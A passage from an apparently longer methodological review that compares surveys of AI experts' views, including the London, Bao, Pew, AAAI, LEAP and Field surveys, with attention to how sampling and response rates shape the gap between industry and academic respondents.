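Bao's dissertation breaks down opinions by research field, but its main analyses of risk and regulation don't include workplace. The London survey is more useful here because it reports some results by sector. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 topics. The table shows the topics that have sector figures, and a question about the text and images companies use to train their models.

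| | Firms | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| Companies should need explicit permission to train on a creator's work | 43% | 47% |

The difference on hype (exaggerated claims about AI) is the most convincing of the four. O'Donovan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00002, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by luck if the two groups were the same. They report the same p-value for the difference on the environment and for a privacy comparison unrelated to workplace, so at least one of the three may be a mistake. If about 600 of the answers came from firms, a gap of 7% against 4% would give a p-value closer to 0.001. Even with 50 topics to compare, a p-value that low would be unlikely to arise by luck.

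The survey doesn't show why company researchers worry more about hype, but it may be because they have to deal with it, from their own marketing departments or from customers who expect too much.

The gap on jobs is small enough to be due to chance, and the paper gives no p-value for it. The environmental figure rests on only about 48 people, the 1.3% of all respondents who named the environment. If the sectors didn't differ, about eight of them would work in firms, but a result that rounds to 0% means at most two or three did. This suggests a real difference, but the team also had a separate topic for energy and resource use, so company researchers who worried about AI's electricity consumption may have been counted there instead.

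The gap between the sectors on training data was about four percentage points, the same as the margin of error, and the team did not find it significant. A quarter of all respondents thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available material, while more than 65% wanted to require either explicit permission or a right to opt out.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) attributed the 25% support for unrestricted training to people working in the AI industry, and said that academics, by contrast, agreed with the public. In the London paper, 25% is the figure for all respondents. The news story therefore suggests a disagreement between companies and universities that the survey didn't find.

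Even the public and the researchers differ less when "don't know" answers are excluded. In an earlier poll, 37% of people in the UK chose explicit permission, and another 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without these answers, the share who wanted explicit permission was about 49% among the public, 49% among academics and 45% among company researchers.

Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were not clearly more likely to think that most people fail to understand those risks, or that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The sectors also gave similar answers about AI's impact on different groups in society. They therefore seem to disagree about how worried the public should be, rather than about who best understands the risks.

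Concern about hype varied more with respondents' views on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) than with where they worked. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Among respondents, 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Hype was the main worry of 2% of those who thought it inevitable and 10% of those who disagreed, a gap more than twice as large as the one between respondents at firms and those at universities.

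Some of the survey's most quotable results have no reported breakdown by workplace. A majority of respondents said the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. In the 2019 and 2022 community surveys, academics were more critical of industry's influence and keener on sharing trained models, which is reason to expect a similar gap here. Because 77% of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, these majorities may be larger than they would be in a balanced sample. The sample could also have inflated opposition to rapid development. According to Tech Brew, 40% of respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed.

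### A top worry is not a probability

The London survey's best-known result is that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The same group could also give a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, as respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability estimate.

A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and will almost certainly fill elections with false news. If asked for one main worry, this researcher might well write "misinformation". Another might put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name extinction, because nothing else would be as bad. If 100 researchers all gave a probability of 5% and three of them named extinction as their main worry, a newspaper could report either that researchers see a serious risk of extinction or that few of them worry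 about it.

The answers about misinformation show how much the form of the question matters. When respondents could choose several concerns, 77% included misinformation and fake news, but when an open question asked them to name one, only 8.8% of answers mentioned it. The lower figure does not mean that the other 91% of AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation, and the 3% for existential risk should be interpreted with the same caution.

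The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading and coding them by hand after automated methods proved less satisfactory. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate topics, though all three overlap with what AI Impacts asked about. The percentages for all topics add up to about 137%, so one answer could count under several. Combining these four topics would give between 4% and 10.4%, depending on how many answers fell under more than one. The combined share would still be a minority, but it could be about three times the headline figure.

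Karanam reports that the share of answers about existential risk, 3%, was consistent between academia and industry. If about 600 answers came from firms, only about 20 of those were about existential risk, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of a percentage point or more. Still, AI Impacts also found no difference between the two groups when it asked for probabilities, and agreement between two such different questions is better evidence than either result alone.

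O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions because they think a single number hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. That is a fair criticism of a headline median. Their open question shows the variety, but not how many researchers consider extinction a realistic possibility, which a policymaker deciding whether to prepare for it would want to know. Asking the same people both questions would show how the two sets of answers relate.

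### Risks and benefits among journal authors

Bao asked respondents to rate how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The four benefits in the main analysis averaged 5.0, and the four risks averaged 4.8. Respondents rated improving people's health as the most likely benefit (5.3) and giving some people too much power as the most likely risk (5.2).

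These averages combine quite different opinions, so Bao used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. The shares below are from the dissertation and differ from those in the later journal article.

| Group | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| High benefits and high risks | 41% |
| High benefits and low risks | 23% |
| Low benefits and high risks | 21% |
| Medium benefits and medium risks | 9% |
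| Low to medium benefits and risks | 6% |

In a 2020 survey of the US public that used the same questions, no group expected high benefits and low risks. A third of the public expected low benefits and high risks. Researchers saw about as much risk as the public did, but considerably more benefit. The surveys were two years apart, so opinions may have changed between them.

Political views, attention to news and attitudes to scientific authority all helped to predict researchers' answers. More liberal researchers, for example, saw more risk and less benefit. Research field mattered very little. After adjustment for the other traits, life scientists rated the risks 0.16 points lower than computer scientists did, and the benefits 0.14 points lower, so having many doctors and biologists on the list can't have moved the averages far. All the traits together explained only about 10% of the variation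 in perceived risk and 12% in perceived benefit. Workplace could still matter a good deal, but Bao didn't test it in these models.

The London respondents seem more optimistic. According to Tech Brew, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. That 9% is less than half the share in Bao's sceptical group. Part of the difference must come from the questions, because people who expect large benefits and large risks can still believe that the benefits are larger. The London survey also covered more than 90 countries and took place after the release of ChatGPT, while Bao's came before it. With so many differences, it would be unwise to attribute the gap to arXiv. Both surveys are also old by the field's standards, since even the London one closed before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering.

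Bao also asked who should have a say in any new rules on AI. University scientists had the most support, at 91%, followed by regulatory agencies (79%), citizens (76%) and industry scientists (75%). Only 47% would include large technology companies. The mix of workplaces can't explain the support for industry scientists, because even if every industry respondent backed them, about 70% of respondents outside industry must have too. An academic sample might, however, favour university scientists.

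## Pew's survey of AI experts in the United States

AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues, and Bao all looked for people who had written research papers. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation that studies public opinion, invited speakers from business and policy conferences as well as authors from technical ones, and called them all "AI experts". *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 1,013 of these experts with those of 5,410 members of the public. It also reports several of the experts' answers by workplace, with a very large gap on one question.

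### How Pew built its list

With help from outside advisers, Pew chose 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. At least six publish research papers. NeurIPS and AAAI cover AI in general, AIAI covers applications, and AIES, FAccT and EAAMO cover ethics, fairness and social effects. Most of the others are trade shows, policy events or meetings for practitioners, such as the AI in Finance Summit New York and the Summit on AI and Democracy. Pew also included groups that meet at NeurIPS, such as Women in ML and Black in AI, to reach people from groups underrepresented in the field.

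For the research conferences, the team mostly took names, employers and email addresses from the published papers. For the other conferences, it used lists of speakers, and it paid for an email-finding service where an address was missing. It removed people who seemed to live abroad. That left 8,377 names, and the team found email addresses for 7,933.

McClain and colleagues don't report how many names came from each conference, but technical authors probably make up most of the list. A trade conference rarely has more than a few hundred speakers, whereas AI Impacts found about 21,800 authors worldwide at its six research venues in one year.

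Brian Kennedy, one of the researchers, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that the team surveyed only people living in the United States so that it could compare them with the American public. Companies account for a larger share of AI publications in the United States than worldwide, so this limit probably raised the share of company employees in the sample.

### A slow start and a 12% response rate

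Pew emailed the first 600 people in mid-August 2024 and received very few completed questionnaires. It then paused until the academic year had begun, hoping that academics would be easier to reach, and rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more. In September it offered a $25 gift card to a random half of another 400 people. Based on the results, it decided to offer the card to everyone. Pew sent the main mailing on October 3, followed by three reminders, and closed the survey on October 31.

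Some of these changes may have favoured academics. Waiting for the start of term does not make company staff easier to reach, and the gift card, like AI Impacts' $50, may have appealed most to students.

Pew reports a response rate of 12% under AAPOR's strictest definition, which counts the 444 people without an email address as non-respondents. Of the people Pew emailed, 12.8% completed the questionnaire, almost the same as AI Impacts' 13.2% in 2023. Only 41 people refused or stopped partway, while 6,850 never opened the questionnaire, so any self-selection happened almost entirely before people saw the questions.

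### Who answered

Of the respondents, 66% (about 670 people) worked at a college or university and 21% (about 210) at a private company. Another 4% worked for non-profits, 2% worked for government, 1% were self-employed and 5% were not in paid work. The company group is too small for detailed comparisons, but it is about three times as large as the one in the 2022 language-processing survey.

Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) shows that only people in paid work answered the workplace question, and those with several jobs answered about the one they considered their main job. A professor who also advises a company would probably count as a university expert. A doctoral student living on a fellowship might answer "not working for pay" and be in neither group.

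Students made up 40% of all respondents, so they could account for as much as 60% of the university group. This probably has little effect on the results about optimism, because those answers hardly varied with age. For example, 57% of experts under 30 and 56% of those aged 30 to 44 expected AI to be good for the country.

Only 21% of Pew's respondents worked for companies, whereas 68% of AI researchers in US payroll records worked in industry in 2019. Pew's non-profit, government and self-employed respondents would also be counted as industry in those records, but adding them raises the share only to 28%. Including speakers from trade conferences should have raised the company share, though there may have been too few of them to change it much, or they may have been too hard to reach because their addresses weren't printed on papers.

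### Why Pew says the results stand only for those who answered

Pew weighted its survey of the public to match census figures and other national statistics on characteristics such as age, education and race. It left the expert survey unweighted because no comparable figures exist for AI experts. Kennedy says Pew therefore can't be certain the sample represents every part of the field properly. Pew warns in its report that the results represent only the experts who responded.

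That is a good reason not to weight the results to the whole field, but it doesn't rule out adjusting for nonresponse, which only restores the balance of the invitation list. Pew knew where many of the invited authors worked, so it could have checked whether company authors were less likely to respond and adjusted for any difference. The methodology doesn't describe such a check.

Pew also gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for the full expert sample. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, because a result that describes only the 1,013 people who answered has no sampling error. The margin makes sense as a measure of chance variation if the respondents were a random sample from a larger group, but it doesn't cover errors from the choice of conferences or from who chose to reply. The same is true of the margins in the next table, which are calculated from the approximate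 sizes of the two groups.

### Confidence in companies

| Answer | Universities | Companies | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 ± 8 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% | 11 ± 8 |
| AI's designers take women's views into account well | 42% | 52% | 10 ± 8 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 9 ± 8 |
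| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 ± 8 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 ± 8 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 10% | 7 ± 5 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% | 5 ± 6 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 12% | 3 ± 5 |
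| Have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives | 47% | 46% | 1 ± 8 |

The gap on companies is by far the largest. It is more than five times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Academics were as sceptical as the public, 59% of whom had little or no confidence in companies, while company staff were less sceptical.

Nearly four in ten company staff nevertheless lacked confidence in American companies, which presumably include most of their employers. In one of the 30 interviews Pew held after the survey, a company employee doubted that firms give much weight to responsibility when deciding what to develop and how quickly to release it.

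The question covered American companies in general and both the development and the use of AI, so a respondent might have been thinking of OpenAI or of a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan. This breadth may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found no such gap in 2019, when they asked about named technology companies. The answers show that company staff trust business more than academics do, but they do not show whether company staff also have more trust in the frontier laboratories.

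### Smaller gaps and similar answers

Company staff were somewhat more positive about AI in general. They were more likely to be excited about it and to expect it to be good for the country. Most of these gaps are about as large as their margins of error, and none would be statistically significant after correcting for the 13 questions that Pew broke down by workplace. A modest real difference is still likely because nearly all the gaps point the same way, although this consistency is weaker evidence because the same people answered every question.

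The eight-point gap on government regulation calls for similar caution. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) call the two groups' views of government similar in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, the report's chapter on these questions. But the gap is about as large as the one on excitement, and the survey can't distinguish either from a gap of one or two points. In the survey, company staff were no more sceptical of government than academics were, which may surprise anyone who expects people in business to distrust regulators.

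University and company experts agreed about how little control they have over AI in their own lives. Nearly equal shares thought AI's designers take the views of white adults into account (74% of university experts and 73% of company experts). The two groups differed by five percentage points or less when asked the same about the views of men and of Black adults.

Other divisions were much wider than most of the workplace gaps. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points, compared with eight points between experts at companies and those at universities. Only 17% of the public expected a positive effect, far below the share in either workplace group.

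### Whether regulation will go too far

Pew also asked whether people were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among all experts, 56% chose "not far enough", 28% chose "too far" and 16% were unsure. (The chapter on regulation gives 21% for unsure experts and 16% for the unsure public, but the full results show that these two figures are the wrong way round.)

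Pew published no breakdown of this question by workplace. Its dataset page, *American Trends Panel Wave 168*, includes the August 2024 survey of the public but not the expert survey, so outsiders can't calculate the breakdown from it.

The missing breakdown matters because academics and company staff may have answered differently. Suppose company staff were 21 points less likely than academics to choose "not far enough", the same gap as on confidence in companies, and everyone else matched the overall figure of 56%. About 61% of academics and 40% of company staff would then have chosen it. A headline saying that most AI experts fear weak regulation would describe the whole sample correctly but not the company staff in it. The gap on confidence in government was smaller, which suggests that the real difference is less than 21 points, but that was a different question, since someone can doubt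 that the government will regulate well and still want it to try.

The published results also give no breakdown by workplace for the questions on serious harm or on AI's effects on particular areas, such as medical care, education, elections and the economy. Of all experts, 20% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, and 46% thought it unlikely. Pew asked only half of the sample about each of the particular areas, which would leave about 100 to 110 company staff per question and a margin of error of nearly ten points for that group.

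### An "AI expert" is not always an AI researcher

To qualify for Pew's survey, people on the list had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related "in any way" to AI, machine learning or a similar topic. A lawyer who advises on AI contracts could truthfully confirm the second point, and only 29 people failed to meet these two requirements. The word "expert" has a much narrower meaning in other surveys. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reported the views of 213 computer science professors at leading American universities as the views of experts. It found that 37% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 3% wanted the private sector to do it. The sample included no company staff, so the survey couldn't show whether they agreed with the professors.

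The table shows which people living in the United States could be on each kind of list.

| Person | Authors at technical conferences | Pew's list | Computer science professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science professor with a NeurIPS paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company researcher with a NeurIPS paper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law professor who spoke at an AI policy conference | No | Yes | No |
| Bank executive who spoke at an AI finance conference | No | Yes | No |
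| Company engineer who spoke at a trade conference but has no papers | No | Yes | No |
| Company engineer with no papers or talks | No | No | No |

Pew's approach has the advantage of reaching some company engineers whom a list of authors would miss, but it also brings in executives and lawyers who do no AI research. Whether including them is a flaw depends on the question. A bank executive may know little about when AI will be able to prove theorems, but may know more than most researchers about how companies use AI.

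The wider definition could make the workplace gap larger. Academics who study AI's harms may trust companies less than their technical colleagues do, and executives who speak at trade shows are often there to promote a product. Suppose 15% of the university group studied ethics or policy, and 77% of them lacked confidence in companies, compared with 57% of the technical academics. Suppose also that 30% of the company group were business speakers, and 25% of them lacked confidence, compared with 45% of the company researchers. The totals would match the survey's 60% for universities and 39% for companies, a gap of 21 points, but the gap between technical academics and company researchers would be only 12 points.

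It could also make the gap smaller. Some company staff at the ethics conferences work on preventing harm from their employers' products, and may be more critical than their colleagues. If these staff made up 20% of the company group and 59% of them lacked confidence, 34% of the rest of the group would have to lack confidence to give the same total. Leaving these staff out would then widen the gap to 26 points, with the university figure unchanged at 60%.

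Pew could test this by comparing the answers of people it found through NeurIPS and AAAI with everyone else's. The best indirect evidence so far comes from the 2022 language-processing survey, which covered only published researchers and found a 24-point gap on private firms' influence. Although that question was about influence rather than responsibility, the result shows that a gap this large can exist among published researchers alone. The executives and ethicists on Pew's list are therefore unlikely to fully explain the 21-point gap in its survey.

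### Later Pew surveys

Pew has continued to survey the public about AI, but its two main reports of 2026 didn't include experts. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 5,119 American adults in February about their use of AI and its effects on society, and Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) questioned 3,488 in June for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. The 2024 survey of experts appears to be Pew's only one so far, and journalists still use it. The Next Web (2026), covering Pew's 2026 findings, again compared the 56% of experts who expected AI to be good for the country with the 17% of the public who did.

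Both of those figures date from 2024, before AI could do much of the work it does now. The answers about government are also out of date. Pew finished the survey days before the presidential election that November, so experts who doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively did not yet know who would run it.

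## Surveys of members, invited panels and personal referrals

Pew added conference speakers to its list because the field includes people who aren't authors. Some survey teams rely even less on author lists and instead poll the members of a society, choose experts for a panel, or ask experts to recommend colleagues.

An early survey shows how much the choice of group can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups, as they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This definition is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

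| Group | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Chance that HLMI leads to an existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI society | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
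| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

The overall median date was 2040, the same as for the AGI conference group, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. People from the AGI conferences had by far the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers. The overall estimate for the probability of catastrophe was 18%, more than twice the figure for either the Greek researchers or the most-cited authors.

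Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the two conference groups knew who was asking. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The team pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, but only three did, too few to show whether many people like Dreyfus were missing. The questionnaire asked for each person's academic discipline but not their employer, so the results can't show whether company researchers differed from academics.

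### Asking the members of a society

A professional society has a ready-made mailing list, but outsiders often can't see who is on it. Müller and Bostrom couldn't get individual addresses for the Greek society's roughly 250 members and had to write to the list as a whole, so they didn't know who had answered and couldn't follow up with the rest. The society admits only published researchers, so its list, like a list of authors, leaves out researchers who haven't published.

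The best-known recent survey by a society comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the main AI conferences. For the association's 2025 report on the future of AI research, an AAAI panel surveyed the AI community and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked in academia and 19% in corporate research. The industry share is close to those in the Pew and language-processing surveys, although the three teams recruited people differently.

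In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered in early 2025 at the latest, so the figure is weak evidence of what researchers think now. Todd found that AI progress over the following 18 months was faster than experts had forecast. The figure also covers only people who chose to answer a society's questionnaire, and the response rate is unknown, as in the language-processing survey.

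### An invited panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, wanted to invite experts rather than hold an open call. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting panel, LEAP, whose members answer a new set of questions roughly once a month. The panel began in June 2025, and 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys.

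The team looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, in four professions:

- **Computer scientists:** highly cited authors of various ages, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences
- **Industry staff:** contributors to the most advanced models, and employees of AI companies that have raised a lot of money
- **Economists:** leading economists in general, and those who study AI and new technology
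- **Policy experts:** research staff at think tanks and similar institutions

LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for taking part in every survey, or about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, so the basic payment comes to almost $230 an hour. That is more than AI Impacts' rate of nearly $190, but LEAP takes about nine hours a year, compared with a single 15-minute survey for AI Impacts.

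Organisers can balance such a panel by *quota sampling*, which means deciding how many people they want from each group and recruiting until they have them. For example, a team might set quotas of 50 academics and 50 company researchers, and have to ask 500 academics and 1,500 company researchers to fill them. The panel would have equal numbers from each sector, but the 50 company researchers who agreed might be unusual among their colleagues.

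LEAP's organisers achieved a similar balance by extending their lists in categories where too few people had joined, then weighting the results so that each profession counted equally. Industry therefore makes up about a quarter of the weighted results. That share reflects a choice about whose views to include, so it doesn't show what proportion of AI experts work in companies.

### Company staff were the hardest to recruit

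The table classifies people by the list on which the team found them.

| Profession | People on the extended lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These figures suggest that people on the industry list were a little over a third as likely to take part as everyone else. The real gap is smaller if the team didn't write to everyone on that long list. Murphy and colleagues also report that company staff made up 36% of the people they invited and 23% of those who answered the first survey, which would make them about half as likely to take part as others. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey they were roughly 60% as likely, so a good hourly rate and a personal invitation evidently didn't solve the problem of low industry participation.

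Staff at frontier laboratories were even harder to recruit. Employees of the ten developers behind the 20 models that took the most computing power made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The team increased the weight of their answers to 16% of the total, so each of them counts about twice as much as the average panellist. With at most 27 such people in the first survey, a few unusual forecasters could noticeably affect the results.

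Company panellists may also answer less regularly. Of the 76 industry staff in the launch group, 57 took part in the second survey, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). That is 75%, compared with 84% of the other experts, though a gap of this size could be due to chance.

The panel has a clear advantage over surveys that rely on old affiliations, because people report where they work when they enrol and the team reclassifies them if necessary. A computer scientist who was invited for a well-known university paper but has since joined a laboratory counts as industry. This is partly why industry makes up 22% of the launch panel, more than the 57 people in the table would suggest.

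That 22% is also a poor guide to the balance among technical experts, because more than half of the panel are economists and policy experts. The panel includes 76 computer scientists and 76 industry staff, so industry makes up half of those two groups combined. Some industry panellists may not do research, but as a group they are well published. The 59% of them with available citation counts had a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists.

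### Forecasts by profession

Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four professions were small and rarely statistically significant. For example, LEAP's second survey asked about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. All four professions gave broadly similar answers for 2027, 2030 and 2040.

The result is reassuring, but a panel of this size can miss moderate differences. In the first survey, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030. A quarter of experts answered 9% or below, and a quarter answered 30% or above. With that much variation and 76 people in each group, the medians for computer scientists and industry staff would have to differ by roughly six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

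The professions also don't correspond exactly to workplaces. Only 54% of the computer scientists were professors, and some worked at research institutes outside universities. Comparing computer scientists with industry staff is therefore close to, but not the same as, comparing academia with industry.

Leaders of frontier laboratories had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while most of the panel expected slower progress. Industry staff on the panel gave forecasts similar to everyone else's, so they presumably disagreed with those leaders too.

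The panel has sometimes been too cautious. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on it to reach 75% by 2030, but according to Todd, models reached 94% by September 2026.

Some LEAP questions are about the panel itself and are easy to misread. In one, the experts predicted what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The panel's makeup affects the correct answer to such a question as well as the forecasts. If the institute recruited many more company researchers before 2030, and they were more likely to call progress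 rapid, that share would rise.

### The 2026 surveys

LEAP continued through 2026, but its published highlights give one figure for all experts instead of separate figures for industry and academia. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen by 2050 if it happened at all.

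The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers May and June. Experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year period. The median forecast was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if progress is slow. A breakdown by workplace would be especially useful here, because people who expect rapid progress and people who expect slow progress are in effect forecasting different risks.

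The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which gives highlights from June and July, doesn't separate the sectors either. The institute's related study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, has one group of 52 AI industry and policy experts and another of 69 economists. The institute's best evidence on differences between workplaces therefore still dates from 2025.

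The spring survey offers a useful comparison with Pew's. In LEAP, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, almost the same as the 56% of Pew's experts in 2024. The two samples of the public were much further apart, at 42% in LEAP and 17% in Pew. LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, and the institute weights it to match the US population on age, education, party and other traits. People who volunteer for long forecasting exercises may well be keener on technology than most people, and weighting by age or party wouldn't correct for that. Opinion could also have shifted between the surveys, and the answer options may have differed.

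### Personal recommendations

*Referral sampling*, also called snowball sampling, means asking people to suggest others. It can reach experts who aren't on any list, such as an engineer well known inside a company who has never published. It also tends to reproduce the mix of the starting group. Suppose 80% of the first participants are academics and the rest are company staff. If 90% of the people academics recommend are academics, and 40% of the people company staff recommend are academics, the new group will again be 80% academic.

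LEAP invited another 172 people through referrals. The institute required them to fit one of its other categories or to have at least 1,000 citations (300 for doctoral students and recent graduates), which excluded only seven of those who enrolled. Referrals seem to have worked well. The lists in the table above supplied 280 of the 339 experts who took part. If most of the other 59 came through referrals, about a third of the people recommended joined, compared with 7% of those on the lists.

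Referrals could also overrepresent people with similar views. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14% of invitees. They don't say how much of this difference came from referrals. When they gave respondents with these ties less weight, the overall results barely changed.

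Recommendations played a larger part in a survey about how to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of 303 experts from papers they considered key or influential, their own professional networks and suggestions from peers. This is *purposive sampling*, or choosing people for their relevance to the question instead of at random. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and many were therefore not AI researchers in the usual sense.

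Of the 303, 76 responded. The published percentages imply these numbers for each sector:

| Sector | Invited | Responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Non-profit | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Other | 34 | 9 | 26% |

Industry's share fell from 17.2% of the people invited to 7.9% of those who answered. The sample is small, but chance alone would produce so large a gap in response rates only once or twice in 100 surveys. More than half of industry's shortfall from an even split, though, came from the team's invitation list, which had twice as many people from non-profits as from industry.

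The respondents judged 27 measures that AI developers could take. Between 70% and 91% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that sharing reports of safety incidents would be effective. For independent audits before a model's release, the range was 62% to 87%. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may be missing practical views on feasibility from industry. Only six company staff gave an opinion, and this shortage matters most for the feasibility result because company staff would have to carry out the measures.

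The instructions probably also made the measures look better, because respondents had to assume that the law required each one, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. A company engineer who thought an audit would be a formality had to set that doubt aside.

Weighting couldn't fix the sample, because only six respondents worked at companies. If the team had weighted industry back up to 17.2% of the total, each of those six would have accounted for almost 3% of every result.

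### Safety researchers as a separate group

Most survey invitations for Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* went to NeurIPS authors, but most of the safety researchers who responded came from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, where Field was doing the study. Of all respondents, 66% described themselves as academics, 16% as industry staff and 9% as safety researchers.

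Although 111 people took part, those percentages fit a total of 86, which suggests that about 25 didn't answer the question about their work. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the published averages are consistent with answers from 55 academics, 14 industry staff and only seven safety researchers.

| Statement | Academics | Industry staff | Safety researchers |
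|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
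| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Academics and industry staff never differed by more than half a point. The survey had so few industry respondents that the margin of error on each difference is about 0.7 points, so the results show no clear gap between the two groups. Industry staff were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least likely to say that safety work wastes time.

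Safety researchers differed much more from academics, scoring 1.7 points lower on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, with a margin of error of about one point. Although there were only seven of them, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the seven probably came from one fellowship, so they may not be typical of safety researchers elsewhere.

The categories also mix workplace with subject. Respondents had to choose between academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and AI safety researcher or professional, but someone who works on safety at Anthropic fits both of the last two. If such people chose the safety option, the industry group left out some of the most worried people in industry, and its answers would make industry look less concerned about catastrophe than it is.

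Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Academics and industry staff were about equally doubtful. This is evidence that the AAAI survey's 76% didn't depend much on its academic majority, though it is weak because Field's sample was small and the two surveys worded the question differently.

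### Recruitment and industry share

| Survey | People the team could reach | Recruitment | Respondents | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Three conferences, a Greek society and 100 highly cited authors | Email, with reminders | 170 | Not recorded |
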